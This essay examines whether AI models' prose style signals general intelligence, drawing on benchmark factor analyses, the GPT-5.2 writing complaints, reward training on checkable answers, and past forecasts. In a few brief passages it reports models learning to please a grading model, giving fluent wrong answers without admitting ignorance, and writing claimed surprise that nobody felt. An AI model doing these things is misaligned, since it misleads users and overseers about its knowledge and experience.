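The *Truesight* post proposes most of what a better test would need, although its author hasn't built one. Models would choose from a fixed list of writers, because a chat model may decline to name a writer it can identify. The list would include recruits whose work had never been public, and the models' results would be compared with those of a standard stylometric program on the same test.

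In one version of the test, researchers would recruit 20 people who have published nothing and have them all write about the same subjects in several genres. The model would read a few samples by each person and then choose who wrote a new piece. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time. The model couldn't rely on memory of the writers or on their choice of subject. Researchers could then change one variable at a time.

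| Change to the test | What a large effect would show |
|---|---|
| Replace the recruits with much-published authors | If accuracy rises, memory of the author matters |
| Let the writers choose their own subjects | If accuracy rises, deduction by topic matters |
| Mask names, places and organisations | If accuracy falls, the model was using factual clues |
| Paraphrase the new piece | If accuracy falls, the model was using style |

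Desai and colleagues have done part of this, using private texts, paraphrases and keywords. But they didn't test whether a model could learn a stranger's style from a few samples, and they used word counts to compare AI models rather than human authors.

Comparing language models with the stylometric program, which counts words, would matter most for the question of intelligence. If the program did as well as the best models, identifying an author from style would not require general intelligence. If the models did much better, and the more capable ones did best, they would be learning unfamiliar styles from very little evidence, and the ability to learn unfamiliar things is part of general intelligence.

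## Whether style and other abilities rise together across models

The claim that good style usually accompanies general intelligence needs evidence from many models and many tests, because testing a handful of rival models on one skill, such as naming authors, can't show how abilities go together in general. Psychologists have studied whether abilities go together in people for over a century, and since 2023 several researchers have applied their methods to language models. They found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But few of the tests involve writing, and part of the pattern exists only because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything.

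### Measuring a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He suggested that a single general ability, g, contributed to performance on all the tests. Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, looks for a small number of hidden dimensions, or factors, that could produce the correlations between tests. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

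If a single factor accounted for everything the tests had in common, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings:

correlation between A and B = loading of A × loading of B

Suppose that tests of reading, arithmetic and puzzles have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Reading and arithmetic would then correlate at 0.72, reading and puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor explains, which is 81% for reading, 64% for arithmetic and 49% for puzzles, or about 65% on average. A factor that explains this much across many different tests is a general factor.

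A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. This sum, called the first component, serves much the same purpose as a general factor. Using few tests inflates its share of the variation. With five tests, the share is at least 20% even if the tests have nothing in common.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A general factor therefore shows how the members of a group differ, but does not measure how capable they are. A group of very weak models would have a strong general factor if the models that were better at arithmetic were also better at everything else.

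### Whether language skill forms its own factor

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained 82% of the variation. One covered comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage or summarising a news article. Another covered reasoning, such as solving maths problems. The third, which the paper called language modelling, covered how well a model predicts text from three large collections and how well it does on BLiMP, a grammar test.

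The tests closest to formal competence therefore formed a separate factor. Its correlation with reasoning was only 0.22, and with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.53. The three models best at predicting text, GPT-NeoX, GPT-J and BLOOM, were no better than average at comprehension and reasoning. The three factors also related differently to how developers built the models.

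| Correlation with | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (logarithm) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.44 |

Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse. Their answers may still read better than anything their base models would produce, so the language modelling factor is a poor measure of style. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of InstructGPT, which scored above 3, while the next best model scored about 1 and most scored slightly below zero. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include creative tasks such as writing poetry or novels.

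Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a single dominant factor instead. They used 12 tests and 591 models, after removing near-duplicates from a set of 3,862. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. This general factor explained 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% for people. Its best indicator was a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions, with a loading of 0.96.

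Ilić and Gignac also found a smaller factor that combined specialist knowledge with what they classed as reading and writing. But the reading and writing tests were two sets of history questions and the pronoun test Winogrande, all multiple choice, so no model had to write a sentence. Ilić and Gignac note that the high correlations between tests may also partly reflect how similar the tests were.

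The two studies probably found different numbers of factors partly because Burnell and colleagues included tests of text prediction. Factor analysis can find a separate ability only if some of the tests measure it. So we can't tell from a general factor found in multiple-choice results alone whether skill at writing prose is part of it.

The same problem affects a larger collection of scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component of the underlying data captured about half the variation. The benchmarks with the most weight in it mostly test science, mathematics and programming, and none is mainly a test of prose. A much smaller second component was high for models that were good at long computer tasks but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" after a colleague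 of the author recognised this profile as that of Anthropic's Claude models.

These studies are good evidence that knowledge, reasoning and coding scores rise together. Their closest evidence on style is Burnell's result on text prediction, which suggests a weak link to those abilities.

### Text prediction and test scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger link. The study compared 31 models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. It also measured each model's loss, in bits per character, on recent text that the model was unlikely to have seen. The paper calls this compression because a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in fewer bits.

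The correlation between loss and average score was −0.93, negative because a lower loss is better. A straight line predicted a model's average score to within about three percentage points, even though the models came from different companies and varied greatly in size and design. This is relevant to nostalgebraist's doubt about whether models become more intelligent fast enough as their loss falls, because among these models a given drop in loss came with about the same gain in score whether the loss was high or low.

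Two differences in method help explain why Huang and colleagues found such a strong link while Burnell and colleagues found a weak one. Huang and colleagues used only base models, so fine-tuning hadn't disturbed the models' text prediction. They also measured prediction on text related to each test, using web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding, and research papers for mathematics. When they compared maths scores with how well the models predicted web pages, the link was much weaker. So even among base models, skill with ordinary prose is a worse guide to mathematical ability than skill with mathematical text.

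The result also concerns average loss, which can hide rare but serious errors, and it measures prediction rather than writing.

### Shared growth

Two abilities of language models could correlate just because developers keep making larger models and training them on more text. Similarly, among schoolchildren of all ages, taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age.

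Suppose that style and reasoning each correlate with release date at 0.8, and with each other at 0.75. Even if they had no other connection, their shared trend would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The correlation that remains among models of the same age is

(0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.11 / 0.36 ≈ 0.31

The correction reduces a seemingly strong link to a modest one. These numbers are invented, but two researchers have made this kind of correction with real scores.

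Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each benchmark, and subtracting it reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, corrected for the number of parameters instead, which reduced the average correlation across 19 reasoning and language tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

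Growth therefore explains part of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained. Some of the rest may come from shared causes that neither correction accounts for. For example, developers of two models of the same size may differ in how much training text they used and how carefully they chose it, and better text could improve many scores at once.

Epoch AI warns that the range of models compared also affects the correlation. It reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but some of those benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test, including a test of prose, would rank those two in the same order, but ranking two models released in the same month is much harder.

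Whether to correct for growth depends on what a reader already knows. A reader who finds a well-written text by an unknown model can infer that the model is probably recent and large, and so probably good at reasoning. For this reader, the uncorrected correlation is the right one to use. But most people who judge a new model by its prose already know this, because they know the text comes from a leading company's newest model. They can learn more only from the correlation among similar models.

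The link among similar models may also have weakened. Krakauer found that the first component captured 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It captured 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically to reason. But he had complete scores for only four of these later models, far too few to establish a trend.

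### One ability or many

The *Claudiness* post offers two explanations for a strong general dimension. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must work on each one. Scores still rise together because developers work on all of these abilities to meet customers' demand for models that can do everything.

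Benchmark scores look much the same whether one ability governs everything or developers work on each ability separately, but the two cases lead to different forecasts. In the first case, better prose means the general ability has improved, so reasoning should improve too. In the second, abilities are contingent on what developers work on, and better prose may only mean that they worked on prose. The post takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

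The best way to distinguish these possibilities is to look for a company that improved one ability and neglected another, as OpenAI did with writing.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5.2 that December. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, and GPT-5.2 mainly for professional work such as spreadsheets, presentations and code. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for a person more often than they did real people.

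At a developer event in January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. He replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that it sometimes neglects one thing when it focuses on another.

GPT-5.2 did improve in the areas OpenAI had chosen. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the most powerful version of GPT-5.2, scored 155.1 in December, the highest score of any model at the time. A reader who used prose to judge whether GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.2 was better at reasoning would have ranked them in the wrong order.

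The evidence that the prose got worse is informal. Nobody seems to have compared the two models in a blind test, and people who complain about a new model aren't a random sample of its users. Some complaints were about more than style. In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins quotes a reviewer who disliked GPT-5.2's "flatter tone" but also said it forgot earlier details in long documents and contradicted itself. Still, company executives rarely volunteer that a new product is worse than an old one, so Altman's admission is some evidence that the prose did get worse.

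The case shows that style and reasoning don't always improve together, but only over a small range. Over ten months at one company, reasoning improved while style apparently got worse. Even at its worst, GPT-5.2 wrote far more coherently than GPT-2, and both abilities improved over several years and large differences in scale.

Altman also treated the problem as fixable, saying he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5 and that even models built for coding should write well. If he is right, GPT-5.2's prose reflected OpenAI's priorities rather than a conflict between reasoning and style. That fits the contingent world, in which good prose takes separate work.

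### Why checkable answers don't reward good prose

The way developers now train models to reason helps explain how style and other abilities can diverge. A developer gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it try many times. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing a number with the correct one or by running the model's code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

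Suppose a model solves the same equation twice, once with a clear explanation and once with a clumsy one. Both answers are correct, so both get the full reward, and training doesn't favour the clear explanation. If clumsy explanations come with slightly more correct answers, perhaps because they repeat intermediate results, training will favour them. Unless the developer rewards good prose separately, the model's prose can change in any way that doesn't reduce accuracy.

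Good prose is harder to reward in training than correct maths. Developers can generate millions of maths problems with reliable answers, but they have nothing comparable for essays because no program can check whether a paragraph is good. They can ask people to choose between two versions, but this is slow and expensive, and people often prefer text that looks good at first sight. They can also use another model as the judge, but then the model being trained learns to produce text that the judge scores highly.

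In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Writing is mostly open-ended, so if they are right, a model's prose should become a worse guide to its reasoning as developers rely more on training on verifiable tasks, and will tend to make the model look less capable than it is.

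Altman didn't mention this mechanism, and limited staff time alone might explain what happened to GPT-5.2. The mechanism doesn't make bad prose inevitable, since a developer can train a model on checkable problems and then work on its writing.

### What a high score shows

A high score on any test, including one in mathematics, might show only that a model is good at that test. Yet people who dismiss good prose as a narrow skill often accept a high mathematics score as a sign of intelligence.

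Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns says users care whether a model can do mathematics, and its score on a particular maths benchmark matters only as evidence of that. He lists several ways this evidence can mislead. A model may have seen the questions in training, the official answers may be wrong, and just changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change a model's score.

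Huang and colleagues found signs of the first problem. Three models in the Qwen series, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better on two maths benchmarks than their loss on mathematical text predicted. The models also predicted the wording of the questions suspiciously well, which suggests that the questions were in their training text. The paper cites another case in which developers added multiple-choice questions to a model's training. Its scores on multiple-choice benchmarks rose by more than 10 points, but its score on open questions about general knowledge didn't change, so the model had apparently become better at the multiple-choice format.

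Tests of style have the same weakness, since a model that does well with short excerpts may not do as well with a novel or a clear set of instructions. Ilić and Gignac also caution that their general factor may reflect achievement, meaning skills a model picked up in training, more than intelligence, which requires handling something new.

Reasoning tests have one advantage, which is that testers can set problems nobody has solved before, so a model can't have memorised the solutions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI's recent work on one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Style has no obvious equivalent, because original writing isn't always good and readers disagree about which writing is. Success on new problems is therefore better evidence of general intelligence than good prose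 is, although even a long run of new proofs shows ability mainly in mathematics.

### Failures on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues instead used a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or so, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in a group test the same skill and differ only in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers gave each question to each of 18 models six times.

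The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts if it tried each question in a group of four questions four times. These five models averaged 86%.

If a model got 97% of attempts right and its errors were random, it would get all 16 attempts right only 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions, though they don't cluster much by skill. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question but rarely failed on the three very similar ones. A tester who had chosen a different version of that question would have drawn the opposite conclusion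 about the models' ability.

Some errors look like the pattern matching that Marcus saw in GPT-2. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false assumption in it. For instance, a model might give the usual answer to a well-known riddle even though one important detail has been changed. But most errors, about 73%, came from misreading a picture, which has little to do with style or verbal reasoning.

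Models do worse on the benchmark than they would on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers didn't test whether people could get 16 in a row right. If errors were random, a person with that accuracy would do so about once in five attempts.

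More importantly, people and models found different questions hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest areas, though people found them easy. Across question types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Part of this comes from how the researchers chose the questions, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model good at something difficult is also good at everything easier. That assumption works fairly well for people, but it fails for models in the same way as the assumption that a good writer can reason.

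### Fluent answers to questions a model can't answer

A model can write equally smoothly whether or not it knows the answer. When the models that Kelly and colleagues tested were wrong, they seldom admitted that they didn't know. Only about 4% of their wrong answers were noncommittal.

Two models with the same knowledge and equally good prose can differ in how far a reader can trust their answers, because one guesses more often when it doesn't know. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first guesses wrongly 24 times and the second only twice, and otherwise they decline to answer. About 71% of the first model's answers are right, compared with about 97% of the second's.

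The second model isn't necessarily more intelligent than the first. How often a model guesses probably depends heavily on whether its training rewarded it for admitting ignorance.

A doubtful tone isn't a reliable sign of error either. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases where they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. A reader who takes a confident tone as a sign of knowledge would therefore be misled most often by the models that hedge least. The researchers didn't check how often the models sounded doubtful when they were right, so the figures may reflect how much each company's models hedge in general more than any ability to detect their own errors.

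## Forecasts drawn from how well models write

Commentators have used models' prose to predict when AI will match people at most intellectual work. Some took good prose as a sign that this would happen soon, and others took bad prose as a sign that it wouldn't. Either kind of forecast can easily go wrong, because style and reasoning don't always improve together. Enough time has passed to check the older forecasts.

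### Two forecasts made after GPT-3

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern urged readers to look at GPT-3's samples because he thought the standard benchmarks missed what was new about the model. Nobody who saw only its scores on tests such as Winogrande would have expected its jokes or its mostly working programming tutorials. He also pointed to GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples and to its falling loss. He had expected progress to slow at around 100 billion parameters, but at 175 billion the loss was still falling in line with the earlier trend.

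He concluded that developers could usefully build models with trillions of parameters, for perhaps $10 million to $100 million each. He expected them to scale GPT-3 up by 100 to 1,000 times, and suggested that the first hundredfold increase might bring human-like performance in many areas. He called GPT a big part of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not the whole of it. He explained this with AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, is the cherry on top.

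Gwern gave no date for AGI. He wrote that the 2020s should be interesting and asked whether they would bring "sigmoid or singularity", meaning levelling off or runaway growth, so no outcome could have proved that part of the forecast wrong.

In July 2021, nostalgebraist predicted that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". He thought most of the recent advance was already in the smallest of the new models, and that extra size mainly made the same abilities more reliable. He expected larger models to automate routine language work and people to make wonderful things with them. But he didn't think they would be smart in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, wasn't. He predicted that they would more often produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but that this would have little effect.

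He also objected that enthusiasts often judged models by whether the samples felt smart to a particular reader. A researcher who wants to find out what a mouse can do puts food at the end of a maze, but a base model given only a prompt has no such incentive to get the answer right. He preferred to train a model directly on a task and see how well it could do.

In 2026, AI systems went beyond producing text that sounds like reasoning and solved several famous open problems in mathematics. The Decoder reported in May that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

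| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Models will keep improving as developers make them much larger | Right |
| Gwern | Much larger models may reach human-like performance in many areas | Broadly right, though developers also changed how they train models |
| Gwern | Few organisations will change their approach, and an "arms race" is unlikely | Wrong |
| nostalgebraist | Models will automate routine work with language | Largely right |
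| nostalgebraist | Larger models won't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't | Wrong |
| nostalgebraist | Little will come of models' abstract reasoning | Wrong |

Gwern did much better, and his one clear mistake was to underestimate how many companies would act on the idea he was defending. His success only weakly supports forecasting from prose, because he also had evidence from the loss curves and from GPT-3's ability to learn tasks. Either would have supported the same forecast even if GPT-3 had written badly.

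### How much of the gain came from predicting text

Gwern's argument was about models that learn by predicting text. Models made their great gains in mathematics after developers also began to reward them for correct answers. Raschka (2025) writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that making models larger still worked at the start of 2025 but hadn't changed much about how they behaved in practice. The exception was OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

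The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a single model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's size stayed the same, so scaling can't explain the improvement.

GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test of scaling alone, because OpenAI made it larger than its predecessors without training it to reason in this way. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, who follows AI progress closely, found it only subtly better than GPT-4, and mainly at writing and emotional intelligence. If that is typical, a model's prose may be better evidence of how much its developer spent on text prediction than of how well it reasons. But this is one person's impression of one model. Developers may also have turned to reasoning because it brought more improvement for the money, even though making models larger would still have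 improved them.

There is also evidence that text prediction produced some reasoning. GPT-4 came out before developers adopted training that rewards models for solving problems, yet it could answer the questions Marcus had used to expose errors in GPT-2 and GPT-3. DeepSeek's model could solve some competition problems before this training began, which was necessary because a model can't learn from rewards until it sometimes succeeds.

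Like the food in nostalgebraist's maze, rewards for correct answers may have brought out abilities that the models had already learned from text, as well as adding new ones. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from each. The most plausible account is that text prediction supplied broad knowledge and unreliable reasoning, and later training made the reasoning reliable enough for long proofs. Neither forecast depended on that later training, although Gwern's cake analogy included it.

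### Why models couldn't write a good blog post

In 2025 nostalgebraist cited models' bad prose as a reason to be doubtful about AI progress. Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as able to prove unsolved theorems, write "extremely good novels" and build difficult software from scratch. A good blog post, nostalgebraist argued, is much easier than any of these, since it only has to be interesting or new in some way. Yet hardly anyone chose to read posts by models. Even on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people expected powerful AI soon, moderators usually removed them.

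He considered several explanations and found none of them reassuring. He didn't think models lacked examples, because they had already read more than enough blog posts. They might need to reason better, but practice on mathematics and coding puzzles wouldn't obviously teach them to find something worth writing about. Their training as assistants might be to blame, but he saw almost no progress on training them differently. Others might hope that automated AI researchers would solve the problem, but he asked why systems capable of that research would be unable to write a blog post themselves.

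This is a good argument that the models of 2025 weren't yet powerful AI, because a system that could do everything on Amodei's list could surely write a good post, but it is a much weaker argument about how soon powerful AI would arrive. Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving within three years. The probability that current models write poor posts might be 0.7 if it is coming by then, because companies are concentrating on code, and 0.9 if it isn't. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of about 0.78, so seeing poor posts lowers the estimate only from 30% to 25%.

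Later events also suggest that bad posts were a poor basis for forecasts. Models have proved previously unproven theorems and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but no comparable evidence shows that they can write extremely good novels. A forecast that the abilities on Amodei's list would arrive together, with blogging first, would have been badly wrong about mathematics.

People who replied to nostalgebraist offered other explanations for the bad posts. One was that models had nothing to say. A blogger first has to notice something in the world, and even "look at this weird rock I found" can make a good post without much reasoning. Another commenter thought that good posts come from the writer's own experience of learning, and that a model has no comparable experience of its training to report. These replies identify a real limit in curiosity and initiative more than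 in style.

How chat models are trained better explains the prose itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one novelist's books was enough to reverse expert readers' preference for human excerpts. Nostalgebraist has since moved towards this view. In 2026 he wrote that the recognisable habits of AI prose show that companies care more about coding than writing, and are not evidence of what models could do. He suggested that developers could train a model to imitate authors by using another model's ability to recognise them, which Piper had tested, as the reward.

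Reader prejudice must also explain some of the reaction, because many people stop reading as soon as they suspect a model wrote the text. Readers' standards may also rise. One commenter already preferred models' answers to LessWrong summaries, and thought posts on the site might become whatever people can't easily get from a model. If so, models could improve every year without writing a post that LessWrong readers want. To keep the standard fixed, the commenter suggested comparing new AI posts with human posts from a set year, such as 2020.

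Some readers, however, follow blogs not only for good writing but also to meet people with similar interests, read about real lives, or discuss what their friends are reading. A model's post could be excellent and still not provide these things, but that would not be evidence about the model's intelligence.

### Model-written posts in late 2026

Websites still treat writing by models as a problem, but for different reasons. Tremlett and Francis (2026) wrote in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that text written entirely by AI was "overwhelmingly likely" to be low in quality or off topic. The forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, now scans every post and labels how much AI writing it contains. LessWrong requires authors to put substantial model-written passages in labelled blocks. A model can write "I was surprised by X" when nobody was surprised, and one moderator explained in the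 discussion under *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* (2026) that readers should be able to trust such a phrase as a report of somebody's experience.

Chris Best, a co-founder of the newsletter platform Substack, argued in *Against Claudefishing* (2026) that the core problem is that readers unknowingly give their attention to text with no human thought behind it. His objection isn't based on quality, so a rule meant to address it would make sense however well models wrote.

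Moderators' opinions are also based on a biased sample of what models can write. People who post AI text carelessly produce most of the obvious examples, while careful users may escape notice, especially when the model imitates a style well. Epoch AI tested three AI detectors, which did well on AI text from plain prompts but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular style.

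One LessWrong user dictates drafts, has Google's Gemini write them up in his style, and edits the result. A moderator looked at several of his popular posts and did not object. Another user was two-thirds of the way through a long series made in a similar way and had noticed nothing wrong with the prose. When he reread the drafts, he found them "basically useless" and began to rewrite them by hand. He blamed his dictation, which had left out steps that other readers would need. He had missed those gaps because the drafts were fluent.

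In *Can AI Replace Me Already?* (2026), the blogger Richard Hanania tested whether his readers could tell his writing from AI imitations. He wrote two articles, then gave Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT the topics and arguments and asked for versions of about 700 words in his style. Readers saw three versions of each article and mostly couldn't pick out his. Nostalgebraist thought Hanania's versions were obvious, because the AI versions used stock devices such as strings of three noun phrases, and suspected that readers who guessed wrongly were looking for the habits of older models. Because Hanania supplied the topics and arguments, the test didn't measure whether the models could find something to say, which was the part of blogging they were supposed to be bad at.

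### Fiction and literary prizes

Models met the bar for short fiction sooner. *Ok AI can write pretty good fiction now* reversed its author's claim, made three months earlier, that AI couldn't write good fiction. Very short stories by Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, had changed the author's mind, but the author wasn't sure when the ability had appeared. Gwern had argued that a fair test would give a model plenty of context, have it write many stories and pick the best. Even a model that rarely writes a good story will probably produce one in enough attempts, so the date of the first good AI story depends partly on how hard people were trying to get one.

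A literary prize can be weak evidence of a model's intelligence, even though the judges compare entries with other published or ambitious work. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* (2026) lists winners that used AI or that people suspected of using it. One is a collection of poems by GPT-2 that won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original poetry book in 2021. Two people had trained the model on 2,108 Slovak works, chosen the best poems and edited them lightly. Few people would call GPT-2 generally intelligent, and much of the judgment behind the book came from the people who chose the poems.

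The usual difficulty is working out how much the model contributed. In 2026 the Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese prize for very short fiction, received 2,107 entries, of which the organisers counted 491 as partly created by AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If the winners had been drawn at random from all the entries, the chance of three or more having used AI would be about 4%. But one of the three apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease, and another rewrote ChatGPT's material extensively.

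The best evidence that models can write well at greater length is a Japanese fantasy novel that won both the grand prize and the readers' prize in a 2025 contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said AI had written the large majority of it, and the publisher later cancelled the printed edition. The book shows that a mostly machine-written novel can please judges and readers of popular web fiction, but it doesn't show how much its author planned or corrected.

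In other cases, people only suspect that AI wrote a text. *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* (Dancey-Downs, 2026) describes the reaction to a story by Jamir Nazir that included the line "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men". Some readers took such lines as signs of AI. The Commonwealth Foundation investigated, said it was satisfied that Nazir hadn't used AI, and made him the overall winner of its short story prize. Strange prose is weak evidence of who wrote a text, and even weaker evidence of what models can do.

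A new French award, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, requires entrants to submit their prompts and describe their process. This will give a much clearer record of what the person and the model each contributed. The prize won't show how the best entries compare with human novels, because every entry must come from a model.

### Two forecasts that discounted good prose

Ruthenis thought people were mistaking a pleasant manner for intelligence. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in early 2025, users reported that it felt much smarter, but in his view it had only acquired a better personality. He admitted making the same mistake with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports. Its summaries struck him as dense and intelligent until he looked more closely. He also thought users do much of the thinking when they brainstorm with a model, by choosing the most sensible reading of what it wrote and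 deciding which ideas to pursue.

*A Bear Case* predicts that language models will become useful tools but not AGI, which will need a new approach and take roughly 5 to 15 years. It also predicts that training with rewards won't generalise much beyond subjects with answers that are easy to check, and that reports of AI making discoveries by itself will turn out to be misleading or selective.

The proofs of 2026 contradict that last prediction. Ruthenis had expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics, but he added that if it did, the rest of his forecast might be invalid. Models haven't solved all of mathematics, but they have progressed far enough to make his forecast of 5 to 15 years much less reliable. His claim about subjects where work is hard to check, such as writing, has held up better.

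Rafael Harth, in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025), divided intelligence into two abilities, generating thoughts and assessing them. He thought models had gone from below to above human level at generating thoughts within a few years, but were much worse at judging which thoughts were any good. He also thought that improving one ability without the other brings diminishing returns. On this view, fluent prose is evidence mainly of the first ability. Harth added that people tend to be most impressed by things they do without knowing how, such as being funny or creative, and that these have been easier for AI than expected.

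Harth estimated that extrapolating recent progress would give about 15 years. Critics replied that companies with billions of dollars would quickly work on assessment once they saw it was holding them back. One critic suspected that reasoning for 1,000 steps isn't very different from reasoning for three. Harth answered that two or three years might be enough to show whether long reasoning depends on a single trick. The long proofs of 2026 support his critics in mathematics, but he had put mathematics in the easiest category. His main claim, about problems where it is hard to tell a good idea from a bad one, is still unresolved.

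### Writing milestones with dates

In a 2016 survey of researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, the combined forecasts gave even odds that AI could write a high school essay by 2026, write a bestselling book by 2049, and do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. Chat models could write high school essays by 2023, roughly three years earlier than forecast.

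The researchers expected human-level AI to arrive 35 years after AI could write a good school essay and 12 years after it could write a bestseller, so they didn't regard either as a sign that general intelligence was about to arrive. A bestseller is also an awkward measure, since sales depend on publicity and the author's fame as well as the prose.

AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060, and a year later that date had moved up to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys. Their fluency may have influenced the researchers, but GPT-4 was also better than earlier models at programming and exams, so the surveys can't show how much of the 13-year change was due to fluency.

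At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI wouldn't be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Two of the tasks are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help. Others include writing short biographies without invented facts and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage could win without the book and screenplay tasks if AI can do the other eight. The bet has a deadline and judges, but fine writing is only one of several abilities it covers and isn't used to predict the rest.

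### What a usable forecast must include

A forecast based on style should say what a model must write, at what length and with how much help. It should name the judges and what they will compare the text with, and set a deadline and a limit on attempts. For example, somemight predict that by the end of 2028 a model will turn a one-paragraph premise into a 90,000-word novel in one attempt, with no human editing. Twenty experienced editors would each read a different AI novel alongside a newly published first novel, without knowing which was which. If at least 15 of them preferred the AI novel, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because that would happen only about 2% of the time if the two kinds were equally good.

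Even then, the forecast would be about novels. For it to predict general intelligence, its author would have to say which other abilities should follow and why. The example of GPT-5.2 shows why that connection needs an argument. The author would also have to estimate how likely the same novel would be if those abilities weren't coming, perhaps because a company had trained a model on fiction. None of the forecasts from 2020 and 2021 included such an estimate.

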